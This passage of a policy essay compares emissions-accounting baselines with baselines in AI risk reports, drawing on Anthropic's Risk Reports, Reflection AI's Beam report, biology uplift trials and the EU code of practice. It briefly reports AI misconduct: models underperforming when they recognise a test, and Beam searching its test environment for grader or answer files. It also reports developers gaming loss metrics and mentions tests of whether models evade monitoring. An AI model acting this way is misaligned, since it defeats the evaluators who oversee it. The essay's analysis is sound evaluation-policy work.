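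Its reason is that the threshold should detect the start of runaway acceleration, and a steady trend may simply continue. The historical rate makes sense for that purpose. It is also easier to check than a guess about a world without AI tools, for much the same reason that a base year is easier to check than a project baseline. The drawback is that AI could come to do a large share of the research without crossing the threshold, as long as something else slows progress enough.

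### What the Risk Reports state

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first report under the new policy. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. The report's summary gives the following ratings.

| Threat | Overall rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models with access to important systems | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
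| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The report sets out to address both marginal and absolute risk for each threat, but the summary gives only one rating per threat and doesn't label it as either. The ratings are also in words, so readers can't subtract one from another. To state its marginal risk as a number, as in the ransomware example, a developer would first have to estimate the expected harm.

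The report also defines absolute risk in an unusual way, as the risk that would exist across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. The July policy instead refers to the risk remaining after the company's own safeguards. The two measures could differ greatly. The remaining risk from a small developer with poor safeguards might be small because it has few customers, but an industry made up entirely of such developers could be very dangerous. Conversely, a careful developer could report a low absolute risk while its competitors put everyone in danger.

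The February definition is a good test of a company's practices because the result doesn't improve when competitors get worse, which protects it against risk creep. But it involves a counterfactual of its own, so it is less like an emissions inventory than like a steelmaker's estimate of what the whole industry would emit if every steelworks copied its own.

The analysis of sabotage uses another baseline. Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that could greatly increase the likelihood of a later catastrophe, for example by 50% or more. The increase is relative, so an increase of 50% would raise a 2% chance to 3%, but a 0.02% chance only to 0.03%. Readers therefore need the original chance to know how much risk the sabotage would add.

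Anthropic concluded in its report that the risks were low and that society would benefit on balance if it continued to develop and release models, because doing so kept the company in a position to do beneficial things. Because Anthropic rated the risks so low, its conclusion did not need to rely on a comparison with competitors. The benefits are harder to assess because they depend on what would happen if Anthropic were not at the forefront of AI, which no one can observe. But the report discusses risks and benefits separately, so a reader can accept the risk ratings and reject the rest.

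The next report, published on 14 August 2026, was less reassuring. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic lowered the safety verdict it had given itself in February and disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months of contractors' exchanges. An estimate of risk "after safeguards" depends on the safeguards being on, which a company can establish from its own logs. This part of an absolute risk assessment can therefore be checked in a way that a baseline cannot.

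The risk rating for misaligned AI, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, rose from "very low" to "low". The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long review, that Anthropic's specific claims would have supported "very low", but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. The change therefore doesn't show whether the models had become more dangerous, or by how much.

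The thresholds had also changed. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists new definitions for automated AI research and new kinds of weapons. Risk Reports would benefit from a rule like the Corporate Standard's on recalculating the base year. Such a rule would require the company to test its latest models against the old definitions as well.

The blogger welcomes the inclusion of both absolute and marginal risk, but expects Anthropic and other developers to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. The blogger also expects them to act if a model is obviously dangerous but hasn't crossed a threshold. If that is right, the written thresholds are a poor guide to what a company will do.

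An outside review shows that there is still room for disagreement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw a private version of the August report and a large amount of other confidential data on automated research. Anthropic could redact confidential information from METR's findings, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

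## Where the comparison between emissions and AI risk holds and where it fails

A developer that subtracts a baseline from its model's risk does something similar to a company that claims avoided emissions. No published work seems to compare the two practices, so critics have not tested the comparison.

The closest published comparisons are about how to limit AI development. In February 2026 Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposed that regulators cap the computing power available for training the most powerful models and issue tradable permits for it. Developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same amount of computing. This is attractive because data centres already meter computing, much as a factory can meter its emissions. But the discount for safeguards would depend on evaluations of risk, so metering alone could not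 determine how many permits a developer needs. Christoph also warns that computing power is not the same as harm. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a related proposal for tradable permits to build computers and robots. Neither proposal deals with the baseline in a risk report.

The Delegation Risk Framework's web page *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation* describes a fixed budget of AI risk under which developers could earn offsets by paying for safety measures elsewhere. It raises the question of whether those measures would have happened anyway, but it covers how to divide the budget, not how to measure the risk one model adds. Gooen, in *About This Site*, acknowledges substantial help from Claude in writing the site.

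### Baselines that flatter the reporter

In both fields, a higher baseline makes the reporter look better, because it increases the avoided emissions a company can claim and reduces the marginal risk an AI developer reports.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Reflection AI rated the risk of Beam, a model that anyone can download, as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This rating means that Beam makes no material difference compared with similar downloadable models. The table compares Beam's scores on four biology tests with two possible baselines. The expert scores are only rough reference points.

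| Test | Beam | Human experts | Best other open model | Beam minus experts (points) | Beam minus best other model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 48.5% | 33% | 59.3% | +15.5 | −10.8 |
| Advanced research problems | 37.9% | 14% | 47.9% | +23.9 | −10.0 |
| Practical virology | 52% | 21.1% | 56.4% | +30.9 | −4.4 |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 61% | 31% | 60.7% | +30 | +0.3 |

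Beam scored highest of 13 models on the pathogen test, but barely higher than the models already available. It scored 30 percentage points higher than the experts. Reflection AI published both comparisons and considered other evidence, such as how often Beam refuses dangerous requests, but the "Limited" rating depends on the comparison with other models. All 13 models beat the experts on the test, yet each developer could use the same comparison to report that its own model makes little difference.

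### What the developer knows and can change

Developers in the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) knew more about their projects than the regulator did. AI developers have a similar advantage, although it is smaller for a model like Beam because anyone can download it and repeat the tests.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also notes that a model may perform worse when it recognises a test. Carbon accounting mostly lacks this problem, because a chimney emits the same amount whether or not anyone is measuring it. An honest AI developer could therefore give a regulator an understated figure. In a DNA design test, Reflection AI found that Beam had searched its test environment for files that looked like graders or expected answers. The search turned up nothing useful, and it doesn't show that Beam held back.

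A developer can also raise the baseline by its own conduct, as HFC-23 plants did by making extra waste gas. If the baseline is whatever is already available, an AI developer raises it whenever it releases a model. On the pathogen test, Beam has already raised the baseline for the next open model from 60.7% to 61%.

In the blog post *marginal risk is bs*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger points out that a developer can reduce its marginal risk by making smaller, more frequent releases, without slowing down. A company that would have added 12 units of risk in one yearly release can add one unit a month instead. If ten companies do this, the total still rises by 120 units a year.

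The comparison is imperfect because the HFC-23 baselines were wrong, since the plants would probably have made less gas without the credits. An AI risk baseline that includes a developer's earlier model is accurate as long as people can still use that model. An auditor checking the baseline would find no error, and would have to ask who had raised it. A developer can benefit from a higher baseline even if it didn't release the earlier model in order to raise it.

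### Why risks don't add up like tonnes

A regulator can add up different companies' scope 1 emissions, but not AI developers' chances of causing the same catastrophe. If ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing one, the chance of a catastrophe is about 9.6%, close to the 10% sum. But developers use similar technology, as Krueger notes, so their models may share a flaw. If all ten models would fail together or not at all, the chance is only 1%.

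In that second case, adding up the absolute risks gives 10%, which is far too high. Adding up the marginal risks gives zero, because each developer can say that the other nine would cause the catastrophe anyway. Neither sum is right, but a regulator worried about catastrophe should prefer the overestimate.

Krueger suggested that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk would be a third to a tenth of the total. A commenter replied with an example of three developers, each 80% likely to build a superintelligent AI and 10% likely to make it safe enough, where the first to succeed determines the outcome for everyone. The chance of disaster is 86.4% with two developers and 89.28% with three, so the third adds less than three percentage points. Krueger accepted the correction, which if anything strengthens the case against relying on marginal figures.

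This difference weakens the argument for absolute risk, since scope 1 emissions are useful largely because they can be added up. The difference matters less for frequent harms such as ransomware, because an analyst can add up the damage from separate attacks.

Responsibility is also less clear for AI risk than for emissions. Delegation Risk Framework raises the question of whether the developer, the company that deploys the model or the user should be responsible. Carbon accounting partly addresses this, since the GHG Protocol lets two companies report the same tonne of emissions under different scopes.

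### Rewards and mistakes

Nobody sells credits for reducing AI risk, so a mistaken risk report doesn't give another company permission to do harm the way an unsound carbon credit does. A developer that reports a low marginal risk can release its own model or use lighter safeguards, under a policy it usually wrote itself.

But the problem of judging what would have happened anyway also arises without credits. Salzman and Weisbach (2024) point out in *The Additionality Double Standard* that it arises whenever a government subsidises an activity. For example, some people who receive a subsidy for an electric car would have bought the car without it.

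Permission to release an AI model can also be worth a lot. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies that gain from getting ahead but bear only part of the catastrophe risk their speed adds, much as a polluter bears only part of the damage from its emissions. In two versions of the model, the contest for commercial leadership explains 44% and 65% of the extra catastrophe risk from racing instead of following a common rule. These figures are calculated rather than observed, but they suggest that a developer could have a strong reason to want a lenient baseline even though it has no credits to sell.

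An AI developer probably has a different incentive from an HFC-23 plant, which earned more for every extra tonne. The developer only has to stay below a threshold, more like the Chinese wind developers, who had to show a return below 8%. A regulator should therefore expect the most questionable baselines in borderline cases.

Mistakes in emissions policy are also easier to correct than mistakes in AI policy. Christoph recalls that the European Union issued too many permits when it started its carbon market in 2005, and prices crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47%. Later cuts can offset many of the extra tonnes, but a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and nothing can make up for a catastrophe that kills millions of people. This is a reason to be stricter about AI baselines from the start. The CDM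 took about seven years after the first warning about HFC-23 to adopt a stricter rule, and a delay that long would be dangerous for AI.

### Which figure is firmer?

The comparison is weakest on measurement. In carbon accounting, total emissions are more certain than avoided emissions, but in AI the total risk may be more speculative than the amount a model adds. To estimate the risk that terrorists will use a model to start an epidemic, an analyst has to guess how many people would try, how skilled they would be, whether they could get the materials, whether the police would stop them and how many people would die. But a researcher can run an experiment to find out how much the model adds to somebody's abilities.

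Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, make a similar argument about AI systems that replace an existing process. In their example, two people score each application an organisation receives, and the organisation wants to replace one of the scorers with an AI system. Nobody knows the correct scores, but the organisation can still test whether the new arrangement is less consistent than the old one. This approach is sensible when the old process still exists and has been acceptably safe, as Chen and colleagues assume. That assumption is harder to justify when the baseline is a competitor's dangerous model.

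A randomised trial can provide a baseline even where no old process exists. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 people had only the internet. The developers' safety classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were off.

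Over eight weeks, the participants worked without instruction in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used does not cause disease. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
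|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but so few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers therefore pooled the results of all five tasks, which they had not planned to do. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a moderate reduction in success and more than a doubling. AI users did tend to get further, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

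Despite the wide interval, the trial had a much better baseline than CDM projects had. The researchers observed the group without AI instead of imagining it, random assignment made the two groups comparable, and others could repeat the trial. The objection is therefore correct that an AI developer can measure a difference more reliably than a wind developer could.

### What the trial leaves out

The trial measured how well novices carried out laboratory tasks with mid-2025 AI, which falls far short of measuring the risk of an attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials, do the work without these simplifications, and combine the tasks, probably while trying to avoid attention.

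Results for novices are also weak evidence about experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that well-resourced groups may gain less from AI in relative terms, but that a modest improvement for them could matter more. For example, if AI doubled a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% and raised an expert team's from 40% to 50%, the novice's relative gain would be much larger, but the expert team would gain 10 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for the novice.

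The findings also go out of date quickly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a review of the participants' conversations with the models, which found that the models often gave incorrect advice and that models from 2026 were more accurate. A new trial might therefore show a larger effect, but it would also take months, and developers would probably have released better models before it finished.

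The measured effect also depends on the type of task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trial in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The two trials don't contradict each other, because answering questions about cells is a different task from keeping them alive. But a developer free to choose between the two designs could report either a large effect or no significant one.

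Even in a perfect trial, someone has to choose the baseline. Hong and colleagues compared AI with no AI, so their result can't show what one model adds beyond another. Reflection AI compared two models. It gave ten people without a science background access to Beam and another ten access to Kimi K3, a competing open model, and gave them five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. On average, the Beam users scored 0.4 and the Kimi users 6.6, but most people in both groups scored zero. One Kimi user, who scored 56, accounted for about 85% of that group's total.

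Reflection AI acknowledges that the trial was too small for a statistically significant result, but concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The many zeros offer some support for this. But no group worked without AI, so nobody can tell whether the person who scored 56 would have done as well without the model.

### From test scores to risk

A difference in test scores does not by itself establish a difference in risk, because the scores leave out how attackers behave, which targets they choose and how an attack would lead to harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output.

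Test scores can be a poor guide to what people do with a model. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). Yet participants in the laboratory trial who could use o3 and several similar models did not complete significantly more of the work than those who could not.

Turning a measured effect into a risk requires more guesswork. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future version of the trial found a fivefold effect, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. Even if they are right about the doubling, the added risk depends on the risk without AI:

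added risk = baseline risk × (risk ratio − 1).

Doubling the yearly chance of such an outbreak adds 0.1 percentage points if the chance without AI is 0.1%, and a full percentage point if it is 1%. No laboratory trial can show which baseline is closer to the truth, so a developer that states its marginal risk as a probability needs much the same speculative estimate as one that states its absolute risk. Measuring the difference a model makes to what people can do is easier than estimating absolute risk, but this advantage largely disappears when estimating how much harm will follow.

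The main exception is a difference close to zero. If a trial showed that a model gave no help to anybody who might misuse it, the added risk of misuse would be about zero whatever the baseline risk. But the trial would have to be precise enough to rule out a meaningful effect. Hong and colleagues designed their trial for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Far fewer people succeeded, which by their calculation left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

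The most reliable numbers in the trial are the counts for each group, 4 of 77 and 5 of 76. They resemble entries in an emissions inventory more than an avoided-emissions claim, because they record what people did. Readers can calculate the difference between the groups from these counts, but couldn't recover the counts if they were given only the difference.

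## What a regulator would have to fix in a reference baseline for AI risk

A regulator could set a reference baseline that every AI developer reporting marginal risk would have to use, so that developers couldn't choose a convenient comparison. AI risks don't add up like tonnes of carbon dioxide, but an invented example that assumes they do shows how much reported marginal risk can depend on the baseline.

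### Five models and three baselines

Suppose the chance of a certain kind of catastrophe is 1.0% a year without modern AI, and the regulator's limit is 0.5 percentage points above the baseline. Developers then release five models in succession, each of which adds 0.4 points. The example assumes that these increases simply add up.

| Model | Absolute risk after release | Above a rolling baseline | Above a fixed-date baseline of 1.0% | Above a developer's own baseline of 1.5% |
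|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 0.4 (passes) | 0.4 (passes) | −0.1 (passes) |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.4 (passes) | 0.8 (fails) | 0.3 (passes) |
| 3 | 2.2% | 0.4 (passes) | 1.2 (fails) | 0.7 (fails) |
| 4 | 2.6% | 0.4 (passes) | 1.6 (fails) | 1.1 (fails) |
| 5 | 3.0% | 0.4 (passes) | 2.0 (fails) | 1.5 (fails) |

Every model passes under the rolling baseline, even though the absolute risk triples by the end. If the regulator blocked each model that failed, the risk would stop rising at 1.4% under the fixed-date baseline and at 1.8% under the developer's own baseline.

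The developer could arrive at 1.5% without lying, by assuming that terrorists are somewhat more skilled than the regulator thinks. Nobody could prove that assumption wrong.

Adding the five models' risks gives 3.0%, close to the 2.96% that would be correct if the models caused catastrophes independently. Addition overstates the risk if terrorists would use only the best model, and understates it if they could do more by combining several.

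The fixed-date baseline can also be unfair. Model 2 fails partly because of Model 1, which may belong to a competitor, so whoever releases first uses up most of the allowance. The regulator could instead compare each model with the world as it was on the fixed date, ignoring all other new models. A competitor's model only as dangerous as Model 1 would then pass at 0.4 points, while a successor that could do everything Model 1 could and more would still fail at 0.8. But many models could each pass at 0.4, so the regulator would also need a limit on absolute risk.

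### What the baseline must specify

A figure such as "1.0% a year without modern AI" means little until somebody defines its terms. The regulator would have to fix at least the six items in the table, where the wordings are only illustrative.

| What to fix | Possible wording | Who would supply the data | How a lax choice helps developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | AI available at the end of 2023 | The regulator | A later date moves more of the risk from AI into the baseline |
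| Models and tools | Named models, search engines and software, with settings for testing them | Developers and independent testers | Generous settings for the old models make a new one look less useful |
| Attackers | Five people with biology degrees and $100,000 | Police, intelligence agencies and scientists | Very skilled attackers seem to need little help |
| Safeguards | The filters that ran during the last six months | Developers' logs | Filters that exist only on paper lower the model's stated risk |
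| Harm | An attack that kills at least 1,000 people | Public health agencies | A narrow definition leaves out some of the harm |
| Period | The ten years after release | The regulator | A short period ends before attackers have learned to use the model |

The period the baseline covers matters most for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw them. Raising the annual chance of a catastrophe from 1.0% to 1.4% raises the chance of at least one in ten years by about 3.6 percentage points.

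Governments, like developers, can gain from a lax baseline. The 1.0% figure would probably have to come from them, because they hold most of the intelligence about would-be attackers. A government whose companies lead in AI has a reason to be generous with its estimate, as host governments had under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). A security agency that exaggerated existing threats to protect its budget would also raise the baseline, making AI look safer by comparison.

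Some of the necessary definitions already exist. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19 refers to a hypothetical programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading universities. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), describes the outsiders who might try to steal a model as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company.

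Such definitions would make experiments easier to compare. The result of a novice trial, such as the simulated biological attack that the Frontier Model Forum describes, depends on who the novices are and what the group without the model may use, and whoever runs the trial currently decides both.

### Reference models in the European code

The European code contains the closest thing to an official reference baseline. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act, but according to the European Commission, its safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Under the chapter's main test, a company decides whether its model's risks are acceptable, using its own criteria and a safety margin. The company can skip part of this work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model".

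Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a model can serve as a reference only if it went on sale before the code's safety chapter was published in July 2025, or if it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received a report on it. The company must also know the reference model well. The code assumes this if the model is the company's own, or if the company has the model's parameters and everything else needed to assess it. There must also be no other good reason to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

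The new model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on up-to-date benchmarks, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

A company with such a model doesn't have to hire independent evaluators before release or give outside evaluators free access afterwards. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the company also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report.

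The code requires a company to know its reference model well, which is an improvement on the companies' own policies. Williams and colleagues explained that a company usually can't verify how dangerous a competitor's model is. Under the code, a company couldn't easily use a competitor's closed model as a reference.

The code also seems to prevent small increases from building up unnoticed. Suppose the reference model scores 60% on a biology test, and a new model qualifies with 61%. If the new model skipped part of the assessment, it apparently can't become a reference itself, so the company has to compare the next model with the one that scored 60%.

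But the reference can still move, because a more capable model can become the new reference whenever the company fully assesses it and judges its risks acceptable. All five models in the earlier example could become the reference in turn if the company's criteria were lenient enough. The company also chooses which reference to use, although it has to justify the choice to the AI Office.

A benchmark also stops distinguishing between models once they all do well. On MMLU, a once popular test of general knowledge, GPT-4 had scored 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to Understanding AI, a newsletter. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. Two models with that score could therefore differ greatly in ability. The code's requirement for state-of-the-art benchmarks should exclude MMLU, but newer tests will also stop distinguishing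 between models as scores rise.

The code uses a rolling baseline for security. It doesn't require a company to protect a model from theft if anyone can download a more capable one. This makes sense, because a thief would have little reason to steal the weaker model. However, the exemption includes no method for comparing models with different strengths, and a model that is weaker overall could still be better at biology than the downloadable one.

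### The European transport rule

Williams and colleagues note that under the rule called *globalement au moins aussi bon* (French for "globally at least as good"), a new transport system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

France applies a version of the rule to automated road transport. The *GAME Implementation guide for automated road transport systems (ARTS)*, from the country's transport safety agency, STRMTG, explains how to demonstrate compliance. ("GAME" stands for the French for "globally at least equivalent".) The guide isn't binding, but the agency agreed its contents with the industry, and following it counts as a sign that a company has complied with the law. A decree in JORF (2024), the French government's official journal, also sets safety rules and demonstration procedures for automated road freight.

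This division between a binding principle and a more flexible guide could work for AI. The law could require a reference baseline, and a guide could list the old models and test settings, which need to change more often. But an industry that helps write the guide can also help weaken it.

Like a rolling baseline, the transport rule compares each new system with the best existing ones, but it pushes risk down instead of up. Suppose a bus line causes 10 serious injuries per 100 million kilometres. A driverless shuttle may replace the bus line only if it causes 10 or fewer over the same distance. If the shuttle causes 8, the next system may cause no more than 8, so risk can't increase a little with each replacement.

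The rule also suits transport because the shuttle usually replaces the bus, whereas a new AI model often adds to the old ones, which criminals can keep using. Even Model 1 in the earlier example would fail the rule if it were applied strictly. The rule would work better where a developer replaces an old model with a new one, but a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

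Buses also have accident records, so an analyst can calculate the existing risk. There is no comparable record of AI-assisted epidemics.

### A common yardstick and how to game it

A list of reference models is useful only if the regulator can tell how a new model compares with them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for comparing models by their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Researchers often use a closely related measure, pretraining loss, taken after the first stage of training. Lower is better for both. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, and cross each limit only after they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI.

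The aim was to slow AI development rather than to report marginal risk, but a regulator that used loss to match new models with old ones would face the same difficulties.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

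Loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. The next table compares four OpenAI models using OpenAI's loss figures and Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
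| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through the more capable o3. A regulator that treated models with equal loss as equally dangerous would conclude that o3 added almost no risk beyond GPT-4o's.

Second, Kaplan argues that developers could easily game the measure. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, lists several of the methods he describes. A developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or leave the training data in a different format from the test. Any of these could make the loss look worse without weakening the finished product. Since customers don't pay for low loss, looking bad on this measure would hardly hurt a developer's sales. To look weak on a broad capability score, a developer would have to sell a worse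 product or deliberately mislead, which an auditor could detect more easily.

Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers to train smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe.

The prediction about gaming is untested because no such limit exists yet. But the HFC-23 plants suggest that companies will game a baseline when it is profitable, since wasting raw materials cost the plants far less than they earned in credits. A regulator should therefore choose a measure that is expensive to distort. A capability score is better in this respect, though a developer could still submit a weakened version for testing and sell a stronger one.

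Even an honest comparison of AI models can mislead if the models are measured under different conditions. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data and in different units, so an outsider can compare the shapes of their curves but not the levels. The capability scores have a similar problem because, according to 机器之心, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. A regulator's baseline would have to fix these conditions, because a developer that tested the reference models more thoroughly than its own new one would understate the difference between them.

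*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming. A very capable model could never use the letter "Z", and its perplexity would then be infinite on any text that contains one. An auditor would notice that, but catching subtler tricks would require reading the training code and data. It may also be unclear what counts as gaming, for instance if a company trains its model to predict several words at once for good technical reasons.

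They would still adopt the limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because a flawed common standard gives people something to improve. That argument is stronger for a reporting rule than for a limit, because a regulator can recalculate a badly chosen baseline if developers have to keep the underlying test results. A company that exploits a badly chosen limit may build something dangerous before anyone corrects the limit.

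Kaplan's proposal keeps loss as an early warning and adds a capability score, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the figures. This would be harder to game than any single number, but someone would have to decide what to do when the measures conflicted.

### Separate lines and no netting

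If Model 5's developer had to report absolute risk as well as marginal risk, readers would see 3.0% next to the 0.4 points, and a rolling baseline couldn't mislead them much. But companies' electricity figures suggest that publishing both numbers isn't enough if targets depend on the more flattering one, so the regulator would also have to specify which number triggers a limit.

The main drawback of reporting absolute risk is that it is very hard to estimate. A developer that published an honest estimate of 3.0% could look worse than one that had chosen its assumptions to get 1.5%. Publishing a range calculated by a common method would help. The European code also accepts descriptions such as "moderate", which avoid false precision but can't show how much several small increases have added up to.

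Developers should also keep claimed benefits out of both lines. Suppose a developer says that Model 1 will speed up vaccine research and so reduce the risk by 0.6 points. Subtracting that from the 0.4 points the model adds gives −0.2 points, which is like the refrigerator factory reporting negative emissions. The claimed benefit needs its own baseline, which is how quickly researchers would have developed the vaccines without Model 1.

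Some benefits are real, however. A model that finds software flaws can help companies fix them before criminals attack, and a regulator that looked only at the harm might block a model that makes the world safer. The developer could report the benefits on a third line, with their own evidence, instead of subtracting them from the harm. Whoever decides on the release could then take them into account.

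### A fixed date with scheduled revision

A regulator should set the baseline at a date before developers knew about the rule. The HFC-23 plants had at least a year to raise their baselines because the baseline period continued after the plan became public. Using the end of 2023 would avoid this problem for AI, and Anthropic already uses that year as an example.

A reference baseline becomes harder to test against as it ages. Testers would need access to old models that developers may have switched off. By 2030 it may also be difficult to find biology students who have never used modern AI, and any who remain may be unusual in other ways.

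The regulator would therefore have to revise the baseline sometimes, but be careful about which changes it included. If laboratory equipment gets cheaper for reasons unrelated to AI, the risk without AI rises, and the baseline should rise too. Adding newer AI models, however, turns a fixed-date baseline into a slow rolling one. If a revision after Model 1 raised the baseline from 1.0% to 1.4%, Model 2 would pass at 0.4 points above the baseline instead of failing at 0.8. The regulator would have to take the same care with the "similarly safe" test, since a company can use a newly assessed model as its next reference.

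A regulator would also have to revise the measures it uses. According to 机器之心, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act identify frontier models mainly by a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. Yet most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable in the world, used less than that in training. Anthropic has been calling for a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. The laws' threshold determines which models they cover and isn't a baseline for marginal risk, but it shows how quickly a fixed number can become outdated.

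A baseline that matches models by loss also goes out of date. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, by Ivanov, examines open-weight reasoning models. Among those with the same perplexity, which is calculated from loss, capability scores rose about half as fast as the best scores among all open-weight reasoning models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure that this holds for closed models. If it does, a regulator that matched models by perplexity would need to update the comparison often.

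Publishing revision dates in advance would stop developers from lobbying for a revision whenever a model was about to fail. It would also leave known errors in place until the next date, so the regulator would need an emergency procedure for serious ones. After any revision, developers should recalculate their old results, as companies do with their base-year emissions.

### Conservative defaults

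When data are missing, a regulator can set a default that is deliberately unfavorable to the reporter. In emissions accounting, a cautious baseline is always low. The CDM assigned a low by-product rate of 1.5% to HFC-23 plants without enough records, and the Paris Agreement's crediting rules set baselines below business as usual.

How a regulator uses a baseline for AI risk depends on the evidence it has about the model. Suppose experts think the risk without AI is between 0.5% and 1.5% a year. If the regulator has a separate estimate of 2.0% for the risk with a new model, it subtracts the baseline from that estimate. If it only has evidence that the model doubles the risk, it multiplies the baseline by two.

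| Baseline | Added risk if the total is 2.0% | Added risk if the model doubles the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 1.5% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |

A low baseline gives a cautious estimate with the first method and a lenient one with the second. A regulator that copied the emissions rule without noticing this could make dangerous models look safe. A better rule would require whichever plausible baseline gives the larger added risk.

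A conservative default will sometimes block a harmless model. When the CDM rejected a good project, the damage to the climate was limited because the buyer had to cut its own emissions instead. The benefits of a blocked AI model are not automatically replaced, and customers may turn to a less careful competitor. The default value can also be arbitrary even if it looks strict, as the CDM's 80% and 90% levels were.

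Developers should therefore be able to replace a default with better evidence. But if they could run ten experiments and submit only the most favourable result, the defaults would mean little. Developers could instead register each experiment with the regulator beforehand and submit every result, which would take time but require no new science.

### Data and auditors

Project developers under the Clean Development Mechanism supplied most of their own data and chose and paid their own auditors. If the regulator fixes the baseline date, an AI developer at least can't raise the baseline by releasing another model. The regulator could also get crime figures from the police and have a public laboratory test the old models.

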